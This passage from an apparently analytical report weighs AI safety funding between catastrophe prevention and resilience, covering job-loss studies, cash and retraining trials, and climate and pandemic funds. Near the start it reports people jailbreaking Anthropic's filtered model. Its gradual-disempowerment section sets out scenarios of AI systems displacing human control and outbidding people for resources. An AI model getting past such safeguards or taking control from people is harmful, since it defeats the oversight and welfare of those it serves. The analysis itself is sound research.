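Prevention is easier to test in one respect, because researchers can run the same AI model thousands of times. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's test of filters that check both a user's request and the model's answer. In an experiment with 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous information from a model, the filters cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. No test of a country's pandemic defences has come close to combining such a large sample with a direct comparison.

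The filters still failed against determined people. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model, a few participants got past every level of the challenge within a week. Filters also protect only models that the developer controls, so they can't stop a criminal who runs an open model without them. Catastrophe defences are meant for this situation.

Gandhi and colleagues say that testing a model's capabilities before release has limited power to predict risk, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society copes. It is even less certain whether alignment methods will work, because there is no superhuman system to try them on.

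Evidence on prevention is better at showing whether a measure changes how a particular model behaves today. For defences that work after dangerous AI has spread, there is better evidence on whether institutions can cope with real attacks and outbreaks, because hospitals, laboratories and software companies have faced them many times. Neither measures how much a grant would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A fund that rejects vaccines or DNA screening because nobody has tested them against an AI-enabled catastrophe would have to reject alignment research for the same reason.

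## Should AI safety money also help people cope with disruption?

An AI safety fund could have two reasons to support the training college that wants to retrain office workers. The first is that widespread job loss might make a catastrophe more likely, for example by destabilising the governments that regulate AI. A fund acting for this reason needs evidence that the college would reduce that risk. The second is to help people who have lost their work, whether or not this changes the risk of catastrophe. In that case, the fund needs to know whether the courses work and whether its money would help people more somewhere else.

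### The harms so far

The best-known evidence on jobs concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. In an August 2026 update, the economists put employment of the exposed young workers 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

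Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company, so a general hiring freeze shouldn't explain the gap, and the gap remained when they left out technology companies. But a company short of money may stop hiring beginners first in some occupations for reasons unrelated to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Its data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks unaided.

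How AI affects children depends greatly on how developers design the product. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided the loss. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on young people will begin with independent research into learning, development and human connection. Zaremba hopes this research will shape the design of AI products and schools' decisions about using them.

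AI can also make information less reliable. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem, most often with their sources. Newer models may do better, but more people may rely on them without checking.

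Public institutions may receive more material than their staff can read. In 2017, an American regulator asked for public comments on its internet rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with automated software. Many of the fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but a language model could now write each one differently.

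All of these harms fall short of catastrophe. The case for treating them as part of catastrophe prevention depends on where they might lead.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most detailed argument that ordinary disruption could end in catastrophe. In its scenario, companies, governments and individuals replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better. Each decision may be sensible, but together they leave people unable to steer the economy, the state or their own culture, even if no AI system seizes power.

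The argument starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because she has earned money through useful work. If AI did nearly all the work, businesses would have less reason to produce what she wanted. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would depend less on educated, cooperative citizens. It might also no longer need human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

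Culture has a similar safeguard, in that an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that nobody benefited from. The three systems also affect one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can pay for lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more workers. The table lists the main steps and the evidence for each.

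| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation | Historical research on taxation, schooling and political rights |
| AI takes over most of that work | None on this scale; the cause of the fall in young people's employment is in dispute |
| Institutions that need people less serve them less | Comparison with oil-rich states, which researchers dispute |
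| Losses in the economy, politics and culture make one another worse | Past cases such as the tobacco industry's lobbying, but none driven by AI |
| People can't regain their influence | None |

Oil-rich states are the nearest thing to a test of the third step. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a government with oil money can do without most taxes, so citizens take less part in politics and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Statistical studies have reached different conclusions about whether oil has this effect. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that it did. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not make them less democratic. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and still has them. But the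 comparison may understate the danger from AI, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

The last step sets a high standard because the loss of influence must be permanent. People might have little influence for a decade and then recover it, as countries have done after dictatorships. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and never again having a realistic way to restore it. Someone can find the earlier steps plausible and still doubt that the loss would last.

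Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people stay rich through investments or government payments while AI systems make most of the decisions. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford food even though the economy is booming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from job loss to people being unable to meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the work to reduce the danger would have to happen in society, by managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

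### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Losing wages would not by itself leave everyone poor. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the income from an automated economy would by default go to the people who own companies, land and shares. If AI systems somehow earned money, governments could tax more than half of it and pay the revenue to citizens. On this view, the most likely result is that a small group of people becomes extremely powerful while everyone else loses influence. The essay guesses that all of humanity losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

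Owning property may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Taxing AI also has a drawback, because if most citizens lived on government payments, they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Funders who worry about AI-enabled dictatorship should be worried even if the essay is right, because permanent control by a small group over everyone else would also be a catastrophe.

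A slow process also leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them solve it, so most work on it can wait. This is a good reason to put off expensive programmes, but a weaker reason to put off collecting data, because researchers in 2035 can't measure how much influence people had in 2026.

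Two papers, one in law and one in political theory, disagree about whether voting would be enough, and neither tests its prediction. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which covers who is liable for the actions of AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep those rights but can no longer use them well. In that future, officials bypass human judgement to save time or money, so people get less practice at making such decisions, and eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge an AI system.

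Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but few ways people notice and fight back. Workers can strike, voters can elect parties that promise to restrict AI, and social movements can make some uses of it shameful. Jedlička thinks the greatest disruption might come from people's reactions to the AI they expect, possibly before it arrives. If so, humanity is less likely to drift quietly into powerlessness and more likely to face serious political conflict on the way.

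A more radical objection is that losing power might not be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett observes that few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy. But the descendants of aristocrats kept their legal rights and shared in the growing wealth, so the comparison fits the mild outcome much better than the severe one.

Even a fund that accepted the whole argument might not support the training college. Retraining helps while there are still jobs that people do better than AI, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world with very few such jobs. Unemployment benefits would keep people fed but make them more dependent on the state. The paper's proposals include measuring what share of major business decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, creating faster and more representative democratic processes,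 and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process, so the best grants for now would probably go to research.

### From job losses to weaker AI governance

Disruption could also raise the risk of catastrophe much sooner. Suppose AI puts millions of people out of work within a few years. They and their families suffer, many of them turn to extreme parties, and the next government is too divided or too hostile to other countries to control dangerous AI.

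Strong evidence links job loss to suffering. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) studied experienced male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the year after the layoffs, their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected.

The political effects are less certain. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that people in western Europe whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) examined more than 800 elections in 20 countries since 1870. After a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 per cent on average, so a party with 10 per cent would reach 13 per cent. The study found no similar rise after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that didn't begin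 in the financial system. Job losses from AI might resemble a financial crisis or one of these other downturns.

Political unrest wouldn't necessarily make AI governance worse. A nationalist government might abandon an international agreement on AI safety, but angry voters might demand the strict rules that safety researchers have wanted for years. American nuclear regulation became stricter in this way after the accident at Three Mile Island. Until someone studies how job losses affect AI policy, a fund can't be sure that calming the public would reduce the danger.

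The value of this kind of grant depends almost entirely on how much danger the disruption adds. Suppose job losses from AI would raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and doubling American unemployment benefits for a year would remove half of that increase. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of these benefits at about $28 billion in the 2019 fiscal year. Each extra $10 million would then cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 560,000. That is less than a fifth of the 1 in 100,000 reduction from the average safety grant in the earlier example, but it would still save more lives than the health programme in the same comparison.

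If job losses raised the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the effect would be 1 in 56 million, and the health programme would save far more people. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a fund could learn more from a few hundred thousand dollars of research on the question than from a large grant for benefits.

### Broad and targeted work

Philosophers had discussed a more general version of this choice before AI safety had much money to spend. Beckstead (2013), in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, distinguishes targeted attempts, which prepare for particular challenges, from broad ones, which improve humanity's ability to handle whatever comes. Alignment research is a targeted attempt, while improving schools, courts and newspapers is a broad one, because it could help with AI as well as with dangers that nobody has thought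 of.

Beckstead illustrates the case for broad work with the example of someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to have good ones. He knows too little to design one, so he would do better to become a teacher or defend scientists from persecution. By the same reasoning, if people today know as little about superhuman AI as he did about telephones, good institutions may help more than early technical research.

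EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* gives the philosopher Toby Ord's reply. He argues that most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since the middle of the 20th century, so work aimed at those technologies can achieve much more than similar work could have achieved in 1500. He also says that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work, so even someone who slightly prefers broad work in principle should give to targeted work. This argument from neglectedness is stronger against funding schools in rich countries than against funding work on new subjects, such as how AI affects voting.

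The same entry distinguishes the number of steps between a grant and its effect from the number of routes to that effect. Income support for displaced workers reduces catastrophic risk only if several uncertain steps all work. With four steps, each with an even chance of working, the whole route would have about a 6 per cent chance. A project that strengthens courts or elections might have as many steps on each route but far more routes, because these institutions also help to prevent wars, dictatorships and badly handled pandemics.

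People who expect slow AI progress also have more reason to fund broad work than people who expect superhuman AI soon, because the benefits may take decades to appear. A child who benefits from a better school today will still be too young to help govern superhuman AI if it arrives in five years, but could be running the agency that regulates it if it arrives in 50.

### Helping people for its own sake

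The case for helping people who lose their livelihoods does not depend on AI threatening civilisation. Even if developers solve alignment, act with good intentions and build AI that eventually makes everyone richer, years could pass between the first job losses and any fair sharing of the gains. If AI took 50 years to go from doing a fifth of today's work to doing all of it, most workers could finish their careers and children could prepare for different lives. But no existing benefits system could easily keep up if it took three years.

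The worst of this could fall on people in poor countries, who have had little influence over AI and may be among the last to gain from it. A town that relies on call centres could lose most of its income to software that a foreign company owns and a foreign government taxes. The national government might have neither the money to support the workers nor the power to tax the company. AI safety funds rarely pay for work on this problem. Siddarth and Zaremba say in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that the need for better economic evidence is especially urgent in low- and middle-income countries.

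The cost of helping people also depends on where they live. The health programme described earlier can save a life for about $5,000, while paying one American $1,000 a month for a year costs $12,000. A fund that wants to help people directly should compare retraining with the best ways of helping people anywhere, and most schemes for office workers in rich countries would probably do badly in that comparison. Work on job losses in poor countries is more likely to do well, because a small payment makes a much larger difference there.

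*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) argues that resilience should be the central goal of public policy on AI, because experts disagree strongly about how fast the technology will advance and what risks it brings. It contrasts this with governments' do-nothing approach to social media and wait-and-see approach to AI. The argument is sound for a government, which is responsible for its citizens' jobs, health and safety all at once, but a philanthropic fund can choose one of these and leave the rest to others.

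Forethought also wants society to prepare for more than an AI takeover. It expects very rapid AI progress to force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. These include decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship, who owns resources in space, and whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. It argues that people can't leave all of them to future AI. Most of the items on its list are as serious as a takeover or last as long, so they support a wider definition of catastrophe, but they only indirectly support a programme for displaced workers.

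Forethought researchers Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor apply this thinking to donors in the podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). They discuss paying for work by AI systems during a period of very fast progress. If such work became cheap and good, a donor who had saved some money could buy far more research with it than they could now. However, saving the money for later would not help someone who needs to pay rent this month.

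### What helps people who lose their jobs

Retraining is most people's first idea, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a national American experiment, researchers randomly chose what level of public help each jobseeker in 28 areas could receive. Fortson and colleagues (2017) found in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* that individual help from an adviser raised earnings. Access to money for training did not raise them further within 30 months, though some people in the comparison group found training elsewhere.

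Other studies are more encouraging. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) studied an American programme that offers retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Some of the officials who reviewed applications were stricter than others, so similar workers got different decisions largely by luck. Over ten years, approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total than those who were rejected. By the tenth year, however, they were no longer earning more per year.

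Programmes that train people for particular jobs, in cooperation with employers, have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reviewed four randomised trials in which participants earned 14 to 39 per cent more in the year after training. These programmes mostly served people on low incomes and selected applicants carefully. A 50-year-old accountant might gain less, especially if AI was also becoming able to do the job she retrained for.

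Wage insurance, a less familiar option, pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job accepts a new one at lower pay. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared American workers who were just above and just below the qualifying age when they lost their jobs to foreign trade. Those who qualified found work faster and earned more over the following years, and the resulting higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments covered the scheme's cost. But wage insurance can only help people who find another job.

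Cash helps people whether or not they find work. OpenResearch, a laboratory that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to start, ran one of the largest trials of cash payments. According to Observer, the trial followed 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois for three years. About a third received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. The trial cost $60 million, of which Altman gave $14 million.

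People who received cash payments spent much of the money on essentials and had more freedom to choose where to live and work. The payments didn't cure chronic illness or make housing affordable. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reported that people who got $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower, and they did not find better jobs.

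Whether this counts as success depends on the programme's purpose. If jobs are available, leading people to work slightly less is a drawback. If AI has taken the jobs, that drawback is much smaller and the security matters more. The trial can't show what would happen then, because its participants lived in an economy with plenty of work and knew the payments would end. Altman himself has become less enthusiastic about fixed cash payments and has suggested giving everyone a share of AI computing power to use or sell.

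### What a fund can add to public spending

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million jobs programme is the largest philanthropic commitment to this work among the funds described earlier. Siddarth and Zaremba divide it into three areas. The Foundation will pay for better measurement of AI's effects on jobs, wages and prices. It will support workers and communities through the changes, with possible projects on job searches, unemployment insurance, wage insurance and paths into growing industries. It will also study ways to share the gains if wages become a smaller share of the economy, such as public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska.

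Compared with public spending, $250 million is very little money. At the 2019 rate, it would pay for American unemployment benefits for a little over three days. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of those benefits at about $470 billion for the 2020 fiscal year, during the pandemic, and at that rate the money would last less than five hours. It would cover direct payments of $1,000 a month to about 21,000 people for a year.

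It is a large sum for research, however, enough to pay for four trials as expensive as OpenResearch's. If one of them showed how to make unemployment benefits 1 per cent more effective, the improvement would be worth about $280 million a year at 2019 spending levels. Charities can also test ideas that would embarrass a government if they failed, and publish the failures.

Some of the most useful work may be preparation. In 2020, American states struggled to pay unemployment benefits on time, partly because they relied on decades-old computer systems. Siddarth and Zaremba want to help governments develop the ability to run such programmes. They also suggest taxes and payments that adjust when the share of income going to workers falls. A legislature could agree on such a rule while the economy was healthy, so that payments would begin in a crisis without a new law.

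However, a pilot takes time, and AI may cause disruption before it finishes. OpenResearch's payments ran for three years, and Hyman needed ten years of data to find that the gains from retraining faded. A fund could get faster results by studying programmes that already exist, or by testing small changes to them with a state government that has the records.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in some of the answers. Its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, and it plans to study taxes on unusually high profits, which could fall on OpenAI. Altman has joined those who consider talk of a "jobs apocalypse" overblown, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers*. Neither fact makes the programme a bad one, but its researchers will be more credible if they can publish without the Foundation's approval. It would also help if other funders paid someone with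 no connection to OpenAI to study the same questions.

### Naming the aim of a grant

An AI safety fund could ask every applicant whose work deals with disruption whether the project would make a catastrophe less likely or has another aim, such as helping people find work. Applicants who say it would make a catastrophe less likely must describe the steps by which it would do so, identify the step that the grant would change, and give evidence for the others. If the project has another aim, the fund should state that aim openly and compare the project with the best other ways of achieving it.

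A project to measure how many important decisions governments hand over to AI could name gradual disempowerment as the route to catastrophe it addresses. The evidence for several steps in that route is weak, but the project would produce some of the missing evidence. The training college would probably have to say that its aim is to help its students. It could still win a grant from a budget for displaced workers if it showed that its students did better than similar people who got an adviser or cash instead.

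Work on institutions can count as building resilience or as preventing catastrophe. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's $10 million Trust in American Institutions Challenge gave $9 million to CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California. The award will expand an AI platform that tracks legislators' votes and donations, Observer reports. Helping voters understand their government is worthwhile in itself. To get money meant for preventing catastrophe, CalMatters would have to explain how the platform might lead to better control of dangerous AI, perhaps by showing which legislators take donations from the AI companies they regulate.

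Applicants will learn to describe a route to catastrophe if doing so helps them win funding. Staff can guard against this by asking whether they would still want to make the grant if that route did not exist. If they would, they are probably paying for the direct benefits, and the money should come from a budget whose donors have agreed to that purpose. Staff can likewise ask whether they would still want to make a grant defended as a way to win allies for AI safety if it won none. Humanity AI does not need to claim that its grants prevent extinction, because its call is openly about giving communities power over AI.

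## What do climate and pandemic funds show about paying for both?

Governments have spent more than 30 years deciding how to split climate money between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world. Since 2022 they have faced a similar choice over pandemic funding. Writers on AI took the word "adaptation" from climate policy, along with some of its arguments.

### How climate funds came to pay for adaptation

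The 1992 UN climate convention mainly aimed to stabilise the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. It also required rich countries to help vulnerable poor countries pay for adaptation, but most of the early money went to cutting emissions (mitigation). This was partly because the Global Environment Facility, the convention's first funding body, paid the extra cost of projects that produced global environmental benefits. A wind farm in India could qualify because lower emissions help everyone, but a sea wall in Bangladesh was a poor fit because it mainly helps the people who live behind it. Some campaigners also suspected that adaptation meant giving up on cutting emissions.

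In 2001 governments agreed to set up several new funds, including one only for adaptation, the Adaptation Fund. It raised money by selling its 2 per cent share of the carbon credits earned by emission-cutting projects in poor countries. It approved its first projects in 2010. The price of the credits collapsed soon afterwards, and since then the fund has depended mainly on donations.

The much larger Green Climate Fund pays for both kinds of work. When governments launched it in 2011, they asked its board "to balance the allocation" between adaptation and mitigation, according to Gender Climate Tracker's *Launching the Green Climate Fund*. The board did not agree on a figure for that balance until 2014. Germanwatch, a German environmental group, reports that the board adopted a second proposal after several members rejected the first.

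The Green Climate Fund's board decided to aim for a 50:50 balance between mitigation and adaptation "over time", as recorded in *Sixth meeting of the GCF Board (B.06)*. It also wanted at least half of the adaptation money to go to particularly vulnerable countries, including the least developed countries, small island states and African states. In 2015 the Paris Agreement extended the idea to climate finance in general, which it said should aim for a balance between the two, but it gave no percentages.

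### What counts as half

Governments have never defined this balance between adaptation and mitigation, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), a service that tracks public climate money. Developing countries mention adaptation needs slightly more often than mitigation needs, but the mitigation needs they have costed add up to more. A fund could therefore call its spending balanced if it gave each aim the same amount, approved the same number of projects for each, or paid in proportion to need.

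*Policies and procedures for the initial allocation of Fund resources* records that the Green Climate Fund chose to count its funding in grant equivalents, which include only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift. If the fund lends $100 million on easy terms and the repayments are worth $60 million in today's money, the loan counts as $40 million, whereas a $100 million grant counts in full.

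The dollar amounts in the table come from the Green Climate Fund's *Portfolio dashboard* (2026), and the percentages come from the fund's latest annual report. Both describe July 2026.

| Way of counting | Adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | $10.3 billion (50.47%) | $10.1 billion (49.53%) |
| Grant equivalent | $8.0 billion (60.14%) | $5.3 billion (39.86%) |

About 78 cents of each dollar the fund approves for adaptation amounts to a gift, compared with 52 cents for mitigation. A solar farm can repay a loan by selling electricity, but a sea wall earns no revenue, so the fund provides about 81 per cent of its money for public adaptation projects as grants.

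The fund's annual report says that it has reached parity, which is true if funding is counted at face value. By the measure the board chose in 2014, the fund has gone well past the target, and a strict reading of the rule would now favour mitigation. GCF Watch's *UPDATES*, which follows board meetings on behalf of campaign groups, reports that a civil society observer doubted an earlier figure of 59 per cent for adaptation because energy projects dominate the portfolio. Energy is the largest single category, at $3.9 billion, but the four adaptation categories total slightly more than the four mitigation categories.

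Some projects serve both aims, so someone has to decide how much of their funding counts toward each half. For example, the fund has put $295 million into a plant in Jordan that will use renewable energy to turn seawater into drinking water. The split also measures approved funding rather than spending. By July 2026, the fund had paid out only $6.9 billion of the $20.4 billion it had approved.

A single fund can balance its spending without balancing climate finance as a whole. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. The Green Climate Fund approved a record $3.26 billion in 2025. Even if half of that was for adaptation, the adaptation share would equal only about 6 per cent of what rich countries gave poorer ones for adaptation in 2024.

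### The gap that remains

The UN Environment Programme compares climate adaptation needs with funding every year. Its 2026 report estimates that developing countries need $305 billion a year, or $420 billion by 2035 after inflation, according to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026). Developed countries provided $28.2 billion in public money in 2024, $1 billion more than the year before. Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of adaptation finance was loans, with about half of that lending on commercial terms.

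At COP30, the UN climate conference held in Brazil in November 2025, countries called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. The deadline was five years later than developing countries wanted, as Hurley, Ainger and colleagues (2025) report in *COP30 wrap*. Devex's *Special edition* notes that the text doesn't specify whether the money should be public or private.

It doesn't give a starting figure either. Three times the 2024 amount would be about $85 billion a year, while three times the $40 billion that countries had promised to reach by 2025 would be $120 billion. The difference, about $35 billion a year, is more than all the public adaptation money that developed countries provided in 2024. Even $120 billion would meet less than a third of the estimated need.

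At COP31, held in Türkiye in November 2026, countries failed to agree on an overall text, mainly because of a dispute about fossil fuels. The tripling goal remains, but with no baseline or clear way to track progress, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Countries did adopt a separate decision on finance, which Libnanews' *COP31* describes as a programme of workshops, reports and deadlines that brings no new money for adaptation.

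Money counted as adaptation funding may also do less for adaptation than the label suggests. The UN Environment Programme looked at 111 investments from 13 funds and facilities and found a strong adaptation rationale in only 15. Another 75 treated resilience as a secondary benefit, and 21 had no direct focus on adaptation. An AI safety fund that set aside a fixed share for resilience could similarly meet its target by relabelling work it already wanted to support.

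### Who benefits and who pays

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts its emissions shares the climate benefit with the whole world. Most adaptation protects a particular place. Suppose a country would suffer 2 per cent of the world's climate damage. If it spends $10 million on cutting emissions and prevents $50 million of damage worldwide, only $1 million of that benefit stays at home. If it spends the same money on a sea wall, it might prevent $30 million of damage, all of it at home. The country therefore has a strong reason to build the wall, even though cutting emissions would prevent more damage overall.

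Actual spending partly fits this pattern. Developing countries spend about $50 billion a year of their own public money on adaptation, nearly twice what they receive for it from developed countries. The blogger climateer, in *Is An Ounce of Mitigation Worth a Pound of Adaptation?*, concludes that society needs less outside help to see the value of adaptation, because its benefits are local and arrive soon. He accepts that both are neglected but chooses to work only on mitigation.

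Some governments have good reason to build a sea wall but can't afford one. Low-income countries may need to spend around 4 per cent of their national income on adapting to climate change. Many of them did little to cause the warming, so part of the case for paying them is fairness rather than where a dollar achieves most. Investors who want a return rarely fill the gap. Adaptation has made up only 30 per cent of the Green Climate Fund's private sector portfolio since 2015, although its share has been rising.

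Adaptation can have global benefits, and mitigation can have local ones. Research on drought-resistant crops can help farmers on several continents, and closing a coal power station gives its neighbours cleaner air. An AI safety fund would do better to check who benefits from each project than to infer this from its category.

### What a model with both options recommends

Economists have tried to calculate the best mix of mitigation and adaptation. De Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009), in *AD-DICE*, started from DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the world economy that William Nordhaus developed. DICE has a planner who chooses how far to cut emissions, and it includes adaptation only indirectly, in its estimates of damage. De Bruin and colleagues made adaptation a separate choice. In simplified form, the cost of climate change in each period is

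cost = G × (1 − P) + C(P)

where G is the damage that would occur without adaptation, P is the share of it that adaptation prevents, and C(P) is what that adaptation costs. Cheap measures come first, so the cost rises faster and faster as P approaches 1. The planner adds protection until preventing a little more damage would cost more than the damage itself.

The best policy in the model combined adaptation and mitigation, and adaptation removed roughly a third of the damage on average. Adaptation accounted for most of the savings in the early decades and mitigation for most of them later, because a sea wall helps as soon as it is built, whereas emission cuts change the temperature slowly.

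Early benefits from adaptation aren't a reason to delay cutting emissions. *Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2010) used a different model. The planner in that model began cutting emissions while damage was still low, because the climate responds slowly, and postponed most adaptation spending until the damage had grown.

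The two options are also partial substitutes, as an invented example shows. Suppose climate change would do $100 billion of damage, and preventing a share P of it through adaptation costs 300P³ billion dollars. The table shows the total cost of damage and adaptation with and without emission cuts that halve the damage, excluding the cost of the cuts themselves.

| | No adaptation | Best level of adaptation |
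|---|---|---|
| **No emission cuts** | $100 billion | $78 billion |
| **Cuts that halve the damage** | $50 billion | $42 billion |

Adaptation saves $22 billion without the cuts but only $8 billion with them. The cuts save $50 billion if nobody adapts and about $36 billion if people adapt as well as they can. Each option makes the other less valuable, but the total is lowest when the planner uses both.

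The planner in AD-DICE acts for the whole world, so the model can't show what separate countries will agree to pay. It also assumes that adaptation brings benefits in the same period in which people pay for it, which is truer of air conditioning than of a large dam.

Neither model is evidence that 50:50 is the right split. The Green Climate Fund's 50:50 rule was a compromise between governments with different interests, so a philanthropic fund has no reason to copy it.

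### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund began in 2022 with backing from the G20 group of large economies. The World Bank hosts it and the World Health Organization (WHO) advises it. It pays for pandemic "prevention, preparedness and response" in low- and middle-income countries. Prevention can mean stopping spillover, the passing of a virus from animals to people. Preparedness includes laboratories, trained staff and plans, and response means acting once an outbreak has started.

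The fund awarded $885 million in its first two rounds. About $129 million of this, or 15 per cent, was emergency support for ten African countries during the 2024 mpox outbreak. The other $756 million went to longer projects. In both rounds, the fund prioritized disease surveillance and early warning, laboratories, and the public health workforce.

These subjects match the "detect" part of the WHO's checklist for assessing a country's readiness, which groups abilities under "prevent", "detect" and "respond". The "detect" part covers laboratories, surveillance and staff, while diseases that spread from animals come under "prevent". So although the fund's stated purpose includes prevention, its priorities mostly begin to work after a virus has reached people.

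Conservation and health groups have complained about this approach to pandemics. *Want to Prevent Pandemics? Stop Spillovers* (Vora and colleagues, 2022) called for governments to protect tropical forests, control the wildlife trade, make farms safer and improve health care where spillover is most likely. *The Costs and Benefits of Primary Prevention of Zoonotic Pandemics* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) estimated that such measures would cost about $20 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the value of the lives lost to new animal viruses in an average year.

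That comparison shows only that the measures would be worth paying for even if they prevented a small share of the deaths, not how many spillovers they would stop. Laboratories can also help to detect a virus that escaped from a research centre or that a terrorist made, which forest protection can't do. And the Pandemic Fund doesn't exclude animal health, since it asks applicants to consider people, animals and the environment together.

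The imbalance may arise partly because the countries applying for money design the projects. A better laboratory helps the country that builds it deal with everyday diseases as well as pandemics. Protecting a forest may prevent an outbreak that would have killed people mostly in other countries, and health ministries have little control over logging. A fund with two aims can underfund either one. Climate funds neglected adaptation in their early years, whereas the Pandemic Fund has given little attention to stopping outbreaks at their source.

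An AI safety fund could unintentionally have the same problem. It would probably receive many plans to protect hospitals and towns if it invited proposals from hospitals and local governments, and many plans to study models if its staff and applicants all came from AI research.

### Where AI work falls between global and local

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), classifies global public goods by whose efforts determine the result. Emission cuts add together, so every country's contribution counts. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does it worst, because the disease can spread again from there. Other goods, such as deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth, need only one success. The table applies this classification to work that an AI safety fund might support.

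| Work | Who benefits | Whose efforts matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Everyone, if developers use the results | The team that finds a solution, then every developer of dangerous models |
| Screening DNA orders | Everyone | The least careful suppliers |
| Early detection of outbreaks | Everyone, but nearby people most | The countries that detect outbreaks most slowly |
| Repairing hospital software | Mostly the hospital's patients | Each hospital |
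| Support for displaced workers | Mostly those workers and their towns | Each government |
| Trials of such support | Any government that uses the results | One good research team |

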